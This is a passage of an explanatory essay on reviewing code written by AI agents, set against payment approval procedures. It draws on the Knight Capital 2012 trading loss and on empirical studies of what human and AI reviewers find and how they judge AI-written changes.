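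The problem may also be in code that the diff doesn't touch. Anthropic's reviewer examined a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found that existing code nearby was silently wiping stored encryption keys each time the system synchronised. A person reading only the changed lines would have had little reason to look there.

GitHub warns that agents often write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job, and that other agents then copy the duplicate. If three forms each have their own copy of the Irish postcode rule, a developer who fixes one may leave two that still reject D6W.

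### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million after installing new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

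The servers ran SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, a feature it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. "Yes" now meant that the order belonged to the exchange's program, but on a server with the old code it still turned on Power Peg.

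Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, 2012, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. When orders with the flag reached that server on August 1, it kept sending trades for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

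Knight missed several chances to prevent this or limit the damage, and most of them resemble ordinary accounting controls:

| What Knight failed to do | Closest equivalent in a payments department |
|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after the 2005 change | None |
| Have a second technician check the installation | Counting the benches at the depot |
| Act on 97 automatic emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, sent before the market opened | Reading a report of rejected payments |
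| Compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | Reconciliation, which exposed Citibank's Revlon error |
| Stop trading automatically when positions passed a set limit | A limit on payments |

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits.

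The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the losses. A second technician would only have needed to compare the software on eight servers, which takes much less skill than reviewing a diff. But the second technician would have had to check the servers independently, because the first, if asked, would presumably have said they were all done.

Human approval of the new code before the merge probably wouldn't have prevented the losses. The code worked on the seven servers that had it, and a diff doesn't show whether a technician will later miss a server. An excellent reviewer might have objected to reusing the flag while Power Peg was still installed. With a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored the setting instead of turning on Power Peg.

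### Why removing the new code made things worse

Accountants can correct a wrong entry by adding an equal and opposite one. Reverting code is often just as easy, and a fault the checker misses does less damage if the team can undo it quickly.

Knight tried this while the market was open. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still had their flags set to "yes", which activated Power Peg in the old code, so those seven servers began running it as well. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the proportion handled wrongly rose from one in eight to all of them.

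The same thing can happen with the address form. If a new version saves addresses in a different format and the team reverts it a week later, the old code may be unable to read the addresses saved that week. Reverting therefore works well for a self-contained change, but can do harm if data or other programs already depend on the new version.

Reverting the code also couldn't cancel the trades. If the losses built up evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

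GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a rollback plan if a risky change doesn't have one. Knight's experience suggests that the plan should also specify what else must be reverted with the code and how to stop the system if reverting doesn't work.

### What code review finds

A payments checker's main job is to stop bad payments. Code reviewers also try to stop bad code, but much of what they find concerns how easy the code will be to work with later.

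*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 defects from 32 reviews of industrial and student code. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or modify. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects.

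Bacchelli and Bird found that programmers' reasons for reviewing code didn't match what they wrote in their reviews. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the 873 programmers they surveyed. But only 78 of the 570 review comments they classified (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) were about other improvements to the code. Most of the defects were fairly simple logical errors, and only five comments concerned security. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any defect that the code's author fixed without replying.

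These older studies suggest that the number of comments is a poor measure of checking, since a reviewer could write ten comments about variable names and overlook the "or" in the login rule. One senior developer at Microsoft had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. But the studies don't show that reviewers missed many defects. If testing had already removed most of them, even a perfect reviewer would comment mainly on other things.

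For agents' code, Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to classify 19,007 review comments:

| Subject | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Correctness, logic and features | 38.5% |
| Restructuring or removing redundant code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing changes | 10% |
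| Security | 2.9% |

The 38.5% isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 14% because it includes suggestions about features as well as defects. The model also agreed with a human classifier on only 79% of a test sample. The comments come from a small minority of agents' pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests it studied, so any problems people noticed in them went unrecorded.

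### What the reviewer learns

Improving code can be valuable even when nothing is broken, whereas a payments checker gets no comparable benefit from tidying an invoice. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two versions of a system with the same functions. Adding features to the poorly structured version took 28% longer, and fixing errors 36% longer.

Reviewers also learn about the code as they check it, which helps them check the next change, whereas a payments checker can do a good job for years without learning much about the goods being paid for. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Most also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was generally deeper and more likely to find subtle defects.

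This advantage may shrink as agents write more code. When AI had written the code, the practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* ranked running it higher among their uses of time, and ranked writing feedback and considering the design lower. If these rankings reflect how they work, they may check the current change more thoroughly but teach each other less.

AI reviewers don't fully make up for this. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or code improvements, while people also asked questions, discussed tests and explained concepts. Developers adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions, but only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions.

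### What reviewers want to see in AI-written changes

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports answers from 239 practitioners, apparently the same group as in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* They answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes:

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Usually approves because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approves after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
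| Blocks the change if a doubt remains that they can't resolve in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops reviewing if it is unclear who owns the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

More respondents said they run or inspect the tests when AI wrote the code (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), but fewer said they would approve the code mainly because of the tests. This is sensible, since a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough reason to approve it.

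Reasoning through the critical cases gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the agent, but it works only if the reviewer knows which cases are critical. The Revlon approvers also reasoned about their payment and still approved it by mistake.

Reasoning about code also becomes less reliable as the code gets more complex. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept or reject a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

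The same experiment casts some doubt on whether reviewers are stricter with AI. Labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions. The survey, by contrast, records what people say they do. Yu and colleagues also found rising approval rates, which hardly suggest growing strictness.

The two results may also differ because an agent's pull request raises questions that a label on a small revision doesn't, such as who can explain the code. People reviewing agents' work also often have an AI's comments to read. Duma and colleagues found that, in projects with both agent and human pull requests, only 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had comments from people alone, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

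In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked people how willing they were to accept code changes that had passed automated tests, without asking for more explanation. For all eight types of change, respondents were less willing when AI had written the code. The researchers treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, partly because the question about AI always came second.

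The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does: 146 people rated the AI-written version lower and only 21 rated it higher. This is a little surprising, because reviewers can get unusually good independent evidence about a refactor. They can run the old and new code on the same inputs and check that the results match, which is about as close as checking code gets to checking that a ledger balances.

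### Which of the five conditions carry over

Two of the conditions for a real check apply to code just as they do to ledger entries. The checker has to be a separate person with separate interests, so the developer who assigned the task can't be the only checker. The checker must also be able to refuse without penalty.

The condition that checkers have enough skill and time needs adapting for code. A payments department can train a clerk to check almost any invoice, but an excellent programmer may be a poor checker of an unfamiliar login system. A team therefore has to assign reviewers to code they know and give them time based on how complicated and risky a change is, even if it is only one line long.

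An approval record can tie an approval to an exact version of the code, but Knight's losses came from a server that didn't have the new version. For code, the record should also show which version is running on each server, and someone should compare that with the version the team approved.

A team that simply copies the payments procedure won't meet the condition of independent evidence. The depot counts the benches whether or not the checker asks, but usually nobody produces equivalent evidence for a diff. The reviewer or someone else has to create it by writing down expected results, comparing the old and new code, or trying a forged token. Each of these takes time, and the reviewer can still overlook a case that nobody thought to test.
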